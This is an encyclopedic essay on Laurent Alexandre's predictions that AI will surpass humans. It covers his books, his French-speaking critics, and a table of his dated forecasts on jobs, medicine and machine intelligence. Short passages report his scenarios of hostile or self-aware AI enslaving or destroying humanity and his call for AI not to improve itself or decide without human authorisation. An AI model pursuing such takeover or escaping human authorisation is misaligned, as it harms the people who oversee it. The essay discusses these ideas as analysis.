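# Laurent Alexandre's predictions that AI will surpass humans, and how they have fared

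## Who Laurent Alexandre is and what he argues

Laurent Alexandre (born 1960) is a French urological surgeon, entrepreneur and essayist. For about ten years, he has argued in books and many talks and interviews that artificial intelligence will surpass human intelligence and make much skilled work lose its value, and that France is doing almost nothing about it. He co-founded Doctissimo, a French health website, sold it in the late 2000s and later headed DNA Vision, a genomics company. He is himself a graduate of the École nationale d'administration, the school that trained France's senior civil servants, and in November 2026 he demanded that the state dismiss every senior official who does not understand AI.

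Alexandre came to AI from medicine. *La géopolitique de l'IA et de la robotique* (Miailhe), an interview from shortly after his best-known book came out, lists two of his earlier books, *La Mort de la mort* ("The Death of Death", 2011) and *Les robots font-ils l'amour ?* ("Do Robots Make Love?", 2016). The 2016 book poses twelve questions about transhumanism, the view that people should use technology to extend human abilities and lifespan. Alexandre is broadly in favour of it. He is not an AI researcher, and in his early talks he tended to take his timelines from researchers such as Yann LeCun, then a head of AI research at Facebook.

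### The Senate talk of January 2017

On 19 January 2017 Alexandre spoke for about twenty minutes at a public hearing on AI in the French Senate. The Assemblée nationale's *Pour une intelligence artificielle maîtrisée, utile et démystifiée*, which contains the official record, shows that partway through he regretted that more members of parliament had not come. A plain fixed-camera video of the talk drew a million Facebook views in a week and 1.25 million within about three weeks, according to L'Obs' profile *10 choses à savoir sur Laurent Alexandre, gourou de l'intelligence artificielle* (2017). Facebook can count a few seconds of autoplay as a view, so far fewer people will have watched the whole talk. The same profile ranked him among the most sought-after speakers in France, who could charge 5,000 to 12,000 euros a talk.

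The transcript may seem tamer than the talk's reputation. Alexandre told the hearing that the pressing questions concerned "weak" AI, meaning systems with no awareness of themselves, and that nothing like HAL 9000, the murderous computer of *2001: A Space Odyssey*, would arrive soon. He was alarmed about France's economic position, saying that the country exported its AI specialists, imported AI all day through its citizens' phones, and risked becoming a digital colony of Google, Apple, Facebook and Amazon.

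Marie-Claire Carrère-Gée, who had just presented a study of automation and employment, remarked on how many certainties Alexandre had. He answered that he had none and that the future was unpredictable. Both had a point, since he disclaimed certainty but had just announced that AI would overtake the best radiologists before 2030.

### The argument

Alexandre starts from the claim that intelligence is the main source of power. *La Guerre des Intelligences* (Picard, 2018), a review by an emeritus professor of neuroradiology, quotes the opening of his 2017 book, where he writes that evolution gave humanity intelligence to survive in the wild and that we now dominate the world through it. Alexandre then applies this idea to individuals. He calls intelligence "the mother of all inequalities", and his evidence includes a 14-year gap in life expectancy between people with a low IQ and people with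 a very high one. (IQ is a test score that ranks a person within a human population, with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 15.) Income, schooling and childhood health presumably account for some of that gap, so the figure is poor evidence that intelligence itself prolongs life. The rest of his argument requires only the looser claim that people and countries with more intelligence to draw on tend to do better, which is easier to defend.

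At the Senate, Alexandre said that AI would become free relative to biological intelligence. He reasoned from textbook economics that when a good becomes free, its substitutes (whatever does the same job) lose their market, while its complements (whatever people use alongside it) become worth more. Cheap AI should therefore ruin workers who do what AI does and enrich those who use it well. He added that robots are expensive and improve slowly, whereas software is cheap and improves fast. Many people missed this at the time, including, he thought, the employment experts in the room. The workers most exposed may therefore be people with long training who work mainly with information, rather than lorry drivers or cleaners.

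Human brains cannot respond at the same speed. Agence Europe's *La guerre des intelligences*, a review of the 2023 edition, quotes him as saying that biological intelligence is rare, slow to produce and extremely expensive, at a time when AI is becoming virtually free. His argument could be strengthened by adding that anyone who has a trained model can copy it at once, whereas a society needs another decade to train each new specialist.

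Alexandre's immediate answer is for people to become complementary to AI. He measures a person's worth in the labour market by how much they add to what AI already does, and in the 2017 book he proposes replacing IQ with a "quotient of complementarity with AI". Education and vocational training come first, but he expects them to help only for a time. At an earlier parliamentary hearing, on 9 November 2016, the Assemblée nationale recorded him as saying that complementarity would be temporary, because a "strong", self-aware AI would eventually be able to replace people altogether. He told Miailhe that teaching would not be enough, that society would use technology to raise intellectual capacities, by which he means brain implants and embryo selection, and that democracy would not survive if the present gaps in IQ remained. In the 2017 book, he predicts that people who get neither the skills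 nor the enhancement will form a separate and inferior humanity, living on a welfare payment for "cognitive inferiority".

Alexandre rejects two gentler proposals. The first is a division of labour in which machines handle data and humans provide care. It applies David Ricardo's 1817 law of comparative advantage, which holds that two countries both gain if each makes what it is relatively best at, even when one is better at everything. Alexandre accepts the economics but argues that specialising in a fragile niche weakens a party's bargaining position. He also expects AI's emotional ineptitude to be temporary, so a humanity that had retreated into nursing would have nothing to fall back on. He compares this to a country that turns its defence industry over to firecrackers in the atomic age. The second proposal is a universal basic income, which he called suicidal at the Senate, arguing that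 it would pay people to stop trying to keep up.

Alexandre can hold these views without predicting the end of work. He told the Senate he was sure people would invent new occupations, and he likes the story of the mayor of Palo Alto who begged President Hoover in 1930 to restrain technology before it destroyed American jobs.

Alexandre applies his argument to countries as well as individuals. If power comes from producing intelligence, a country that only consumes AI is in the same position as a worker who only competes with it. In 2016 he said that France had the programmers but not the data, because American and Chinese platforms had the billions of users whose photographs and searches train the systems. He told Miailhe that his remedy was to free up the European market for data and overhaul education.

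Alexandre's argument is strongest on prices and much weaker on who counts as complementary to AI. Early in the Senate talk, he equated unskilled work with substitutes and skilled work with complements, and said that microeconomics made the verdict inescapable. A few minutes later he described AI overtaking radiologists, who are highly skilled. That example contradicts the equation as a general rule, and he partly conceded this by adding that the link between qualifications and automation was more complex than people had thought. A more charitable reading is that qualifications were never the real test. But then complementarity needs a measure that doesn't depend on whether a person ends up with a job. Otherwise, his statement that by 2050 everyone who is not complementary to AI will be unemployed or in subsidised work is nearly true by definition. His French-speaking critics have other complaints,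 about his use of IQ and his confidence.

### The books

*La guerre des intelligences* ("The War of Intelligences", 2017) set out Alexandre's whole argument and directed it at schools, which he calls an obsolete technology. He reworked the book in 2023 as *La guerre des intelligences à l'heure de ChatGPT*. By then, the cheap machine intelligence he had predicted in 2017 was on readers' phones, so the new edition could appeal to their own experience. The contents list of the Brazilian translation, *A guerra das inteligências na era do ChatGPT* (Alexandre, 2024), suggests how much he rewrote. ChatGPT appears in chapter after chapter, and the later parts of the book are organized by period: 2025 to 2040, 2040 to 2060, and after 2060.

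*Ne faites plus d'études* ("Stop Studying", 2025), which Alexandre wrote with Olivier Babeau, turned the diagnosis into advice for young people. Alexandre told de Pape, in *Face à l'IA, l'université envoie nos enfants au casse-pipe*, that universities are sending students to their ruin. The book recommends that young people teach themselves, take very short courses and learn to direct AI systems.

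In *IA, la présidentielle de la dernière chance* ("AI, the Last-Chance Presidential Election", 2026), also co-written, he turned to the state. In the podcast interview *Les politiques sont perdus face à l'IA*, from November 2026, he said that the winner of France's 2027 presidential election would hold office during the arrival of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human at nearly all intellectual tasks. That is a much stronger prediction than predicting artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI that can do nearly all intellectual tasks at least as well as a person. Neither AGI nor superintelligence has to be conscious by definition, unlike the "strong" AI of his early talks.

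### Does he think AI is dangerous?

Alexandre has warned from the start that AI could become dangerous to humans, though in 2017 he thought the danger was a long way off. He told the Senate that it was more urgent to think about sovereignty, the economy and schools than to fantasise about strong AI, and he cited LeCun's view that no Terminator scenario was conceivable before 2035. His book of that year was darker. Picard reports that Alexandre imagined a self-aware AI with free will, and reminded his readers that *Homo sapiens* had eliminated the Neanderthals, who were culturally advanced too. In the interview with Miailhe, he thought it unlikely that AIs would stay aligned with humans for ever, and spoke of hostile ones emerging in "20 years, 200 years or 2,000 years", a range so wide that it amounts to admitting he did not know when. He was more certain that competition between companies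 and between states ruled out any halt to research.

The 2023 edition has a chapter on the mortal danger to humanity, followed by one on whether the world will unite in the face of AI, which includes a section on the "Nash equilibrium of the race to the abyss". A Nash equilibrium is a situation in which no party can do better by changing course alone, so the phrase describes a race that everyone would like to stop but no one has reason to quit alone. According to Agence Europe, one of the futures sketched in the book has a self-aware AI deciding whether to enslave humans or destroy them. Another section is headed with the claim that technological moratoriums will not hold, but it is in a chapter about making the schoolchildren of 2060 as intelligent as ChatGPT, so it may well concern bans on enhancing brains more than a pause in AI.

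The better source for his view of a pause is Revue Politique et Parlementaire's interview *L'Europe face à l'intelligence artificielle*, which seems to date from early 2024. He said that AI was going too fast, above all for politicians, but he did not think anyone could slow it down. He suspected that many of those calling for a moratorium, such as Elon Musk, had fallen behind and wanted time to catch up. By then he expected AI to overtake the human brain within 1,000 to 2,000 days.

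In November 2026 he went further, saying in *Les politiques sont perdus face à l'IA* that an AI could, rationally speaking, govern better than politicians, but that handing it power would be extremely dangerous because AI was an intelligent species that might become far superior to humanity. He named two limits to consider: AI should not improve itself without control or make decisions without human authorisation.

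Alexandre now places the danger in the next presidential term rather than some time after 2035, and he names things that AI should not be allowed to do. His basic stance has changed much less. In both 2017 and 2026, his main prescription is that society should adapt quickly. He has not explained how the new limits would hold if, as he has long argued, rivalry between states rules out stopping research. That rivalry presumably also gives each state a reason to let its systems improve themselves a little faster than its rivals' systems. He can believe in this race and still want limits, but he then needs to explain who would enforce them.

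### What counts as a forecast

Alexandre has made so many vivid claims that either an admirer or a detractor could fill a page with quotations to support their view. Judging him fairly requires a rule for choosing which claims to assess, set before anyone looks at the results.

A dated forecast is a prediction with a checkable outcome and either a deadline or a trigger, such as a model's release. The claim about radiologists qualifies because it includes a year and a contest. The prediction in a section heading of the 2023 edition that GPT-5 will be more intelligent than 80% of the French more or less qualifies. Its trigger is the release of GPT-5, though "more intelligent" is open to argument. His warning at the Senate that France would be "the Zimbabwe of 2080" without platforms on the American or Chinese scale does not qualify because, although it has a year, nobody could say what would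 settle it.

Each forecast then gets one of five verdicts:

- Right: the outcome came about in time, as worded. Early counts.
- Partly right: a substantial part of it came about in time and another part did not.
- Wrong: the deadline passed, or the trigger came, without the outcome.
- Not yet due: the outcome has not happened by December 2026 and still has time to.
- Too vague to judge: there is no deadline or trigger, or fair-minded readers could not agree on what would count.

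A claim without a deadline earns no credit as a forecast, however prescient it sounds later, because it can never be proved wrong. "AI will transform medicine" is such a claim, though it may still deserve praise as an argument or as advice. A general disclaimer doesn't cancel a dated forecast, so the dates Alexandre gave the Senate still count, even though he told it that he had no certainties. The same rules apply to his critics. Saying that machines would not manage a given task by a given year counts as a dated forecast, but merely calling him a charlatan does not.

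In *Nous devons limoger tous les hauts fonctionnaires qui ne comprennent pas l'IA* (Colombain, 2026), Alexandre says that AI will surpass the intelligence of all humans in 2027, but in the fuller text that accompanies the podcast he says almost all. Only the stronger version requires AI to beat the best living specialist in every field. The weaker version is fairer to judge because it comes from his full answer.

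## What French-speaking critics say, and the replies

Alexandre's French-speaking critics say he misdescribes AI, claims more than his evidence supports, and makes good money by being provocative. Some criticize him by name, while others reject the idea of AGI without mentioning him. The latter's arguments count against him only where he relies on that idea.

### Is AI a being or a tool?

A few hours before Alexandre's Senate talk in January 2017, the computer scientist Jean-Gabriel Ganascia spoke at the same hearing. Ganascia, who chaired the ethics committee of the CNRS, France's national research centre, objected to the phrase "an artificial intelligence". He said that AI is a scientific discipline and that the phrase turns programs into beings. In the Assemblée nationale's record, he doesn't mention Alexandre or attack the singularity, the idea that a machine intelligence beyond ours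 is about to arrive, although his book *Le mythe de la singularité* was due out the next month.

The objection matters because Alexandre's most alarming claims depend on the usage that Ganascia rejects. In *Les politiques sont perdus face à l'IA* he calls AI an intelligent species with which humanity will have to coexist. Unlike a discipline, a species has interests and can turn hostile, and it takes a further argument to show that this is also true of a program.

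The philosopher Anne Alombert takes the complaint further in *L'intelligence artificielle peut-elle être collective ?*. She cites Gilbert Simondon, who in 1958 criticised the habit of treating machines as doubles of man with souls of their own, and Georges Canguilhem, who argued in 1980 that phrases such as "artificial brain" had become advertising and helped hide decision-makers behind an anonymous machine. Her examples are Ray Kurzweil and Elon Musk, but the argument fits Alexandre at least as well. When he predicts that AI will replace a profession, he tends to leave out the employers who would have to choose to buy it.

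Ganascia called the results of deep learning, the method behind today's systems, breathtaking. He cited a Google program that recognised faces with 99.63% accuracy after training on 200 million images. He also shared one of Alexandre's main worries, that private platforms were taking over the work of the state. The United States had just begun asking visa-waiver travellers for their social-media pseudonyms, which suggested to him that social networks now defined people's identity better than governments did.

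Andler and Khamassi (2025), in *IA, quo vadis ?*, separate two aims that AI research has had since the 1950s, which helps show how much of Alexandre's case the objection affects. One is to build a synthetic intelligence made of the same stuff as ours, which would presumably come with consciousness and understanding. The other is to build a substitute that gets tasks done by whatever means work. They add that because intelligence has no agreed definition, nobody can say for certain which tasks will stay beyond machines. In their view, AGI would need autonomy, meaning the capacity to set its own goals, and researchers may never achieve it. They still expect AI to become more powerful.

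Alexandre's economic argument requires only that AI can substitute for human work. A hospital that can buy accurate readings of scans has no reason to care whether the software understands what a lung is. His claims about hostile AIs require, at the very least, systems that pursue goals nobody gave them. Ganascia and the philosophers therefore have a good objection to those claims but hardly any to the economic argument, on which most of his practical advice rests.

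Luc Julia, an engineer and the scientific director of the carmaker Renault, is the sceptic whom Alexandre attacks by name. Julia holds that AI is only a tool, powerful but limited software that people can control. He called his 2019 book *L'intelligence artificielle n'existe pas* ("Artificial Intelligence Does Not Exist"). On 7 April 2026 Alexandre appeared before an Assemblée nationale mission on AI, education and culture, where he reportedly told members to stop the denial and singled out Julia as far too reassuring. He argued that AI was no longer a mere assistant and already beat experts at several kinds of mental work, most visibly programming. The list of hearings in *Création, diffusion et acquisition des connaissances* (Chudeau and Calvez, 2026) shows that the mission heard the two men in separate sessions, so neither had to answer the other.

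The evidence on programming favours Alexandre. Five days earlier, Patrick Pérez, who runs the French AI laboratory Kyutai, had spoken at a hearing held by Opecst, the French parliament's office for assessing science and technology. According to Opecst's *Où va l'IA ?* (2026), Pérez said that language models had gone from primary-school to university level in some fields in a year, and that coding agents had radically changed software development.

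But none of this refutes the claim that AI is a tool, since a crane is stronger than any builder and is still a tool. The word misleads only if listeners take it to mean that AI's abilities will stay modest or that control is guaranteed. Jean-Frédéric Gerbeau of Inria, the national computing research institute, told the same hearing that AI agents raised many questions about loss of control, which is a difficulty for Julia's view. The mission's chairman, Roger Chudeau, called AI a tool, as Julia does, but shared some of Alexandre's urgency. In his foreword he described a formidable tool whose power was multiplying at considerable speed, and said France absolutely had to seize it.

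### How the sceptics' own predictions have done

Yann LeCun, on whom Alexandre had relied for his early timelines, told Opecst in 2024 that advances would be much smaller in the years ahead. He compared AI research to digging until the spade hits granite. Yoshua Bengio, another leading AI researcher, told the same inquiry that AGI could arrive very soon. LeCun gave no deadline, so his forecast is too vague to judge under the rule applied to Alexandre. But if "the years ahead" included 2025 and 2026, he was wrong, as Pérez's account of that period shows.

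Alombert makes a more testable claim, that language models generate nothing new because they calculate the most probable sequence of words from past text and so eliminate whatever is rare or original. This doesn't follow, because each step of a proof can look plausible given the one before even when no one has ever written the whole proof. AI has now solved mathematical problems that specialists had failed to solve, and those solutions are new by any reasonable definition. She may still be right that mass-produced text will make culture more uniform, since that doesn't depend on what the best systems can do.

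Alexandre puts a lot of weight on the example of mathematicians. In November 2026, he said that researchers who had sworn AI would never solve high-level problems were now finding that it could outdo them. He named nobody, so readers can't check who said what. Still, anyone who did say "never" was wrong, since a single counterexample disproves such a prediction. It could never have been proved right, because it has no deadline.

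Other sceptics have fallen back on claims about what happens inside the machine. Raja Chatila, an emeritus professor at Sorbonne University, told Opecst in April 2026 that so-called reasoning models create only a sort of illusion of reasoning. The philosopher Raphaël Enthoven debated Alexandre on French parliamentary television in June 2025. LCP's *Temps forts semaine 24* (2025) summarises Enthoven's view as being that no machine can reach the level of a human mind. Neither man says what result would change his view, so neither has made a forecast. Even if both are right about the nature of thought, an employer could still replace an accountant with AI.

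Gérard Sabah, a retired CNRS researcher who spoke after Ganascia in 2017, was more careful. He explained that a program that sorted pictures of cats had no concept of a cat and couldn't answer any other question about one. That was true of the program he described, though chatbots can now answer many questions about cats. Asked in effect whether strong AI was science fiction or a matter of time, he replied that nobody had proved it either possible or impossible, which is still the case.

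### Three claims at a conference in Wavre

In *Les hallucinations d'un transhumaniste*, a December 2023 column for the Belgian newspaper La Libre, Nicolas Neysen criticizes three statements that astonished him when he heard Alexandre speak at a company congress in Wavre the month before. Neysen teaches digital strategy at HEC Liège, the University of Liège's management school.

Alexandre's opening claim was that AI is more empathetic than people. He said that a hungry doctor pays less attention to patients, whereas an AI is never hungry or tired. Some evidence supports him. Researchers at the University of California compared a chatbot's written answers to patients' questions with doctors' answers, and evaluators found the chatbot's better and more empathetic. Neysen points out two limits that the researchers acknowledged and Alexandre left out. The chatbot's answers were 168 to 245 words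 long and the doctors' were 17 to 62, so the evaluators may have been favouring length. The experiment also involved no consultations, and other research has found that body language, especially eye contact, strongly affects whether a patient feels that a doctor cares.

The point about length also partly supports Alexandre, because a doctor with a full waiting room can't write 200 considerate words to everyone and a chatbot can, which is close to what he was saying about fatigue. The experiment suggests that people may prefer a chatbot's written replies. It doesn't show that AI is more empathetic than humans, and it didn't test what happens when someone in distress talks to a machine for weeks. Chatila warned Opecst in 2026 that conversations with an artificial psychologist could harm vulnerable people. Alexandre now makes a more modest medical claim, that AI treats patients better than doctors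 do "in certain fields".

He also told the congress that human resources departments would be absorbed into IT. He argued that artificial brains would soon surpass human ones, so AI would make strategic decisions and supervise their execution, and human management would become obsolete. Neysen calls the comparison of AI with a biological brain inept and expects instead that companies will need human managers more than ever to protect well-being at work, while AI makes IT systems more autonomous.

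Neither bet has a date, so both are too vague to judge. Neysen's reply is also weaker than it seems, because a company can automate a manager's decisions without building anything like a brain. But he noticed, as Alexandre seems not to have, that the IT department is unlikely to take over everyone else's work if AI lets computer systems run themselves. The upheaval Pérez described in 2026 was in software development, so programmers were among the workers affected early.

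The last of the three statements was that heavy use of AI would make the world greener than ever, because a task does less environmental harm when AI does it. Neysen accepts that this can be true of a single task but objects that it ignores training and the volume of use. Citing a University of Washington professor, he says that training a model like GPT-3 takes about 10 gigawatt-hours, the yearly electricity use of more than 1,000 households, and that the world's daily queries take another gigawatt-hour. By those figures, about ten days of queries use as much electricity as training, so volume is a much stronger objection than training.

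It has also held up well. The International Energy Agency projected in November 2026 that data centres would double their electricity use to 1,000 terawatt-hours by 2030 under governments' stated policies, as Asianet Newsable reported in *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030* (2026). AI facilities account for about three quarters of the increase, or roughly 375 terawatt-hours a year, which is about a thousand times what the queries in Neysen's column would use. The projection doesn't subtract any energy that AI might save elsewhere, so it doesn't show whether the world ends up greener. But Alexandre's argument was about the energy used per task, and total use still rises if the number of tasks grows faster than the energy per task falls. He would need to show savings on a scale similar to the projected increase.

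### What the reviewers made of his evidence

Reviewers of the books also found that Alexandre stretched data. Olivier Jehin, who reviewed the 2023 edition for Agence Europe, thought that Alexandre often presented personal bias as neutral logic and supported it with inadequate data. Jehin's examples include the book's treatment of climate change and its use of witch hunts, Aztec sacrifices and crime since the Middle Ages to argue that the world has never been so safe. Jehin replies that the genocides of the twentieth century alone killed far more people than the Aztecs did.

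Yet Jehin began by calling the book well worth reading, and he agreed that Europe was far behind in new technology. Picard, writing in 2018, was warmer. He credited Alexandre with giving readers a solid basis for thinking about intelligence, and judged some of the predictions "probably exaggerated" but worth thinking about. One was that orthodontists would disappear by 2030 because a dental assistant could scan a patient's teeth and leave the rest to software.

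Both reviews also give evidence that Alexandre acknowledges some difficulties. Picard notes that Alexandre wonders in print how far a human being can really be reduced to a program. In the 2023 edition, Alexandre warned that ChatGPT, when it doesn't know a subject, "makes it up with disconcerting aplomb". By November 2026 he was saying that such hallucinations were disappearing. Chatila had told Opecst in April that errors are inherent in these systems because they are statistical, and that the errors can be impossible to tell from the truth. These positions are compatible, since errors can become rarer without ever reaching zero. The remaining errors may be harder to catch if people have stopped looking for them.

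### The showman and his ranking of people

Neysen begins his column by comparing the Wavre talk to stand-up comedy. He admired the timing and the hours of work that must have gone into it, and the audience laughed a great deal, but he was bothered by the number of approximations on a subject that calls for care. Alexandre's high speaking fees add to the worry. Conference organisers pay for a memorable afternoon and don't ask for a refund when a prediction fails, so a speaker who says "AI is more empathetic than you" will do better than one who explains the word counts.

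Alexandre has something to sell, which is a reason to check his claims but doesn't show that any of them is false. The same is true of his opponents. Ganascia had a book coming out when he testified, and Enthoven and Julia have also sold books on the other side of the question. Discounting everyone with something to sell would leave few participants in this debate. Alexandre's bluntness has one advantage over his critics' caution, in that he sometimes gives a date for a prediction.

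The complaint about how he ranks people concerns more than style. Picard observes that Alexandre knows IQ is a rather mediocre measure but still bases much of his argument on it. The 2017 book suggests that the minimum IQ needed to compete with AI will rise considerably from the 2030s. Alexandre also predicts a separate and inferior humanity, so a reader might understandably find this contemptuous. IQ is also a weak basis for economic predictions, because you can't tell from a person's rank among other people what a machine will be able to do, or what an employer will pay a patient nurse with an average score.

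Alexandre replies that he wants to close the gap. Agence Europe's review quotes him as saying that levelling out cognitive inequalities should be the state's obsession, and he describes the resulting society as "ultra-egalitarian". That is a fair answer to the charge that he simply looks down on people. But at least in 2023, he seemed to Jehin to favour the genetic selection of embryos as the means. Jehin calls this a eugenic solution, and Alexandre concedes that it raises ethical problems. Embryo selection would also do nothing for people already born. For them, an egalitarian could propose making pay and standing depend less on intelligence, but Alexandre's picture of the labour market leaves little room for that.

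## Has AI overtaken people? His forecasts on machine intelligence, medicine and jobs

Alexandre now expects AI to overtake people much sooner than he did in 2017. In his book that year, according to Worldcrunch, he did not expect an AI as versatile as the human brain before 2030. He told Miailhe (2018), in *The Geopolitics of AI and Robotics*, that versatile robots would not be common before then either. In an interview with Le Quotidien du Médecin from around the end of 2018, *Le médecin de demain doit devenir le patron d'une PME high-tech*, he said that for decades no AI would be able to beat people at making decisions with little information. On 28 January 2025, according to the podcast *Laurent Alexandre and the Exponential Rise of Artificial Intelligence*, he told a business dinner that human intelligence would amount to a thousandth of AI's within ten years.

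| Source and date | Forecast | Deadline or trigger | Outcome by December 2026 | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assemblée nationale, November 2016 | AI codes better and faster than average programmers | 2031 | It does | Right |
| Assemblée nationale, November 2016 | Mediocre human coding does not survive AI | End of 2025 | AI outperformed weak programmers, but many kept their jobs | Partly right |
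| Assemblée nationale, January 2017 | AI overtakes the best radiologists | Before 2030 | Strong on some scans | Not yet due |
| L'Obs, February 2017 | A computer's opinion is more reliable than a radiologist's | February 2027 | Plausible for some scans, unproven for the rest | Not yet due |
| L'Obs, February 2017 | Chatbots replace call centres, salespeople, notaries and journalists | None | All four still exist | Too vague to judge |
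| Assemblée nationale, January 2017 | Everyone not complementary to AI is jobless or in subsidised work | 2050 | No independent measure of complementarity | Too vague to judge |
| Picard, on the 2017 book | Orthodontists disappear | 2030 | They still practise | Not yet due |
| Picard, on the 2017 book | Doctors have the role of today's nurses | 2030 | They do not | Not yet due |
| Worldcrunch, on the 2017 book | AI cannot compete with general practitioners | Until 2030 | AI beat generalists at diagnosis | Wrong |
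| Worldcrunch, on the 2017 book | No AI as versatile as the brain | Until 2030 | None yet | Not yet due |
| Miailhe, 2018 | No versatile robots on a large scale | Until 2030 | None yet | Not yet due |
| Le Quotidien du Médecin, about the end of 2018 | AI cannot beat people where information is scarce | For decades | It did in simulated diagnosis | Wrong |
| Le Quotidien du Médecin, about 2019 | General practitioners survive and specialists probably do not | None | Both survive | Too vague to judge |
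| Revue Politique et Parlementaire, 2023 | GPT-5 or GPT-6 comes out within 18 months | June 2025 at the latest | GPT-5 came out in August 2025 | Wrong |
| Alexandre, 2023 | GPT-5 is more intelligent than 80% of the French and causes a social crisis | GPT-5's release | True of written tests, but no crisis | Partly right |
| Revue Politique et Parlementaire, early 2024 | AI overtakes the human brain | 1,000 to 2,000 days, so mid-2029 | Not across the board | Not yet due |
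| *Laurent Alexandre and the Exponential Rise of Artificial Intelligence*, January 2025 | Human intelligence is a thousandth of AI's | 2035 | No unit of measurement | Too vague to judge |
| Colombain, November 2026 | AI surpasses all humans (almost all, in his fuller answer) | End of 2027 | Close for desk work, on the weaker wording | Not yet due |

### GPT-5 and the 80%

Alexandre's threshold for GPT-5 is oddly low, since beating 80% of people on an IQ test takes a score of only about 113. In his essay for Revue Politique et Parlementaire the same year, he credited GPT-4 with a verbal IQ of 155, higher than 99.989% of the French, so by his own figures an older model had already passed that threshold. He may have meant something broader than verbal ability, but in that case a verbal IQ score was the wrong figure to cite.

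That number probably comes from the psychologist Eka Roivainen, who gave ChatGPT the verbal part of a standard adult IQ test and described the result in *I Gave ChatGPT an IQ Test* (2023). The test's makers calibrated it on 2,450 Americans, too few to distinguish a one-in-a-thousand score from a one-in-nine-thousand score, so the 99.989% is an extrapolation from the bell curve. Roivainen also asked the chatbot for the first name of the father of Sebastian's children, and it replied that it lacked the context to answer. In people, a high vocabulary score is decent evidence of other abilities because the abilities tend to go together, but they needn't in a language model.

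GPT-5 surely beat 80% of French people on written tests. It is harder to say whether it beat them at intellectual work in general, since much of that work consists of keeping track of a project for months. The part of Alexandre's forecast about intelligence can fairly be called correct, but the part about a social crisis failed.

### The IQ arithmetic

In the 2023 essay, Alexandre estimated that ChatGPT was gaining three IQ points a month. By January 2025 he had raised his estimate to one point every 4.5 days, which comes to about 81 points a year and 811 in ten years.

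An IQ of 811 has no meaning, because IQ only ranks people. With about eight billion people alive, the highest scorer would get roughly 195, with nobody above them to rank. Even at the slower rate of 2023, starting from 155, ChatGPT would have passed that limit around the middle of 2024, months before Alexandre announced the faster rate. The 4.5-day figure might still describe how quickly successive models' scores rose on one test between two dates, but it can't validly be extended over a decade.

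The "thousandth" has a different problem. IQ has no true zero, so a person who scores 140 isn't twice as intelligent as one who scores 70, and no score represents a thousandth of the intelligence of another. Amounts of intellectual work can be compared this way. Suppose that AI and humanity each did the same amount today. If AI's output then doubled every year relative to ours, it would be about a thousand times ours after ten years. That would be an interesting forecast, and perhaps not a wild one, given how cheaply companies can run extra copies of a model. But Alexandre would have to say which quantity he means.

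### Will AI pass almost everyone in 2027?

The stronger wording of Alexandre's latest forecast could mean that AI will surpass every individual or everyone put together. In his fuller answer he says "almost all", which is a much weaker claim than either.

The range of tasks an AI can do matters as much as the number of people it outperforms. ESSEC Metalab's *If Her Era Has Arrived, What Is Next* reproduces a Google DeepMind scale that grades narrow and general systems separately. Systems at the top level outperform 100% of humans. DeepMind already put some narrow systems there, such as the chess program Stockfish and AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. Alexandre's forecast is therefore only interesting if he means general ability.

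On the weakest reading, he may be nearly right already. The Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025, measures how often judges rate AI agents' work on real paid freelance projects as at least as good as a human professional's. The best agent then scored 2.5%. In *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2. That model still fails on most projects, but it is being compared with a professional in each trade. A randomly chosen French person would presumably score close to zero, because hardly anyone can do the work of an architect, an animator and a data analyst.

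AI has come remarkably close to surpassing every individual in mathematics. Ten days after Colombain published the interview, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026) that he had found the proof with the company's AI, Claude. Alpöge guided the approach, but no human had proved the conjecture unaided since it was posed in 1859.

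AI can help to prove the Riemann hypothesis, but it has done less well at ordinary office work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026), the research group Epoch AI tested six recent models on tasks drawn from its own work. None met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees on any task, although two Claude models matched a contractor at analysing a data centre. The models tended to settle for their first attempt, had trouble picking out the key findings and preferred their own output to better human work.

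Outside forecasters are far more cautious than Alexandre. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the Forecasting Research Institute asked when AI would beat 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, assuming it happens this century. The median expert answered 2050 and the median superforecaster (someone with an exceptional record in forecasting contests) 2047. A single occupation in which AI still fell short would delay that milestone, so these dates are compatible with AI passing most people at most desk work by the end of 2027, but not with it passing every individual. The panel answered in April and May, before the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, and its dates now look rather late.

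Nothing yet suggests that AI is about to outdo all of humanity working together, and it's hard to think of a test that would settle the matter.

Two of Alexandre's forecasts also conflict. In 2017 he ruled out an AI as versatile as the brain before 2030. He later predicted that a truly general AI would overtake people in 2027. He is entitled to revise his view, and the evidence has changed, but at most one of these forecasts can be correct.

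### Medicine: accuracy and replacement

In 2017, Alexandre overstated the evidence for medical AI. He told L'Obs that Californian dermatologists had acknowledged in *Nature* that a computer was more reliable than they were at some diagnoses. The *Nature* paper, *Dermatologist-level classification of skin cancer with deep neural networks* (Esteva et al., 2017), claimed only that the system performed on a par with the dermatologists.

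Radiology has since moved unevenly in his direction. Hernström and colleagues (2025) reported on MASAI, a Swedish randomised trial of breast screening with about 106,000 women. Screening with AI support found 29% more cancers than the usual reading by two radiologists and cut the reading workload by 44%. But radiologists still read the scans, so the trial tested radiologists working with AI. According to the Assemblée nationale's record, the computer scientist Pierre-Yves Oudeyer had told the French parliament's inquiry that people and machines together do far better than either alone in a number of applications.

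General-purpose models were much worse at difficult scans, at least in 2025. *Radiology's Last Exam* (Datta et al., 2025) tested GPT-5 on 50 hard cases. It got 30% right, against 83% for qualified radiologists and 45% for trainees. Newer models have presumably closed some of that gap. Alexandre's ten-year forecast therefore has a decent claim to be right about breast screening but, with two months left, is unproven for radiology as a whole.

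Even if AI were clearly more accurate than radiologists, hospitals wouldn't necessarily need fewer of them. Mousa found in *AI isn't replacing radiologists* (2025) that American training programmes offered a record 1,208 radiology posts that year and that vacancy rates were at all-time highs. Cheaper and faster readings may lead doctors to order more scans, and radiologists do much else besides reading them.

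Alexandre partly predicted this. He told the Senate that radiologists would take on new functions, and a year or two later he told Le Quotidien du Médecin that they would turn to coordination, management and research. He was less careful in another interview with the same newspaper, apparently from about 2019, when he said that general practitioners would survive and specialists probably would not.

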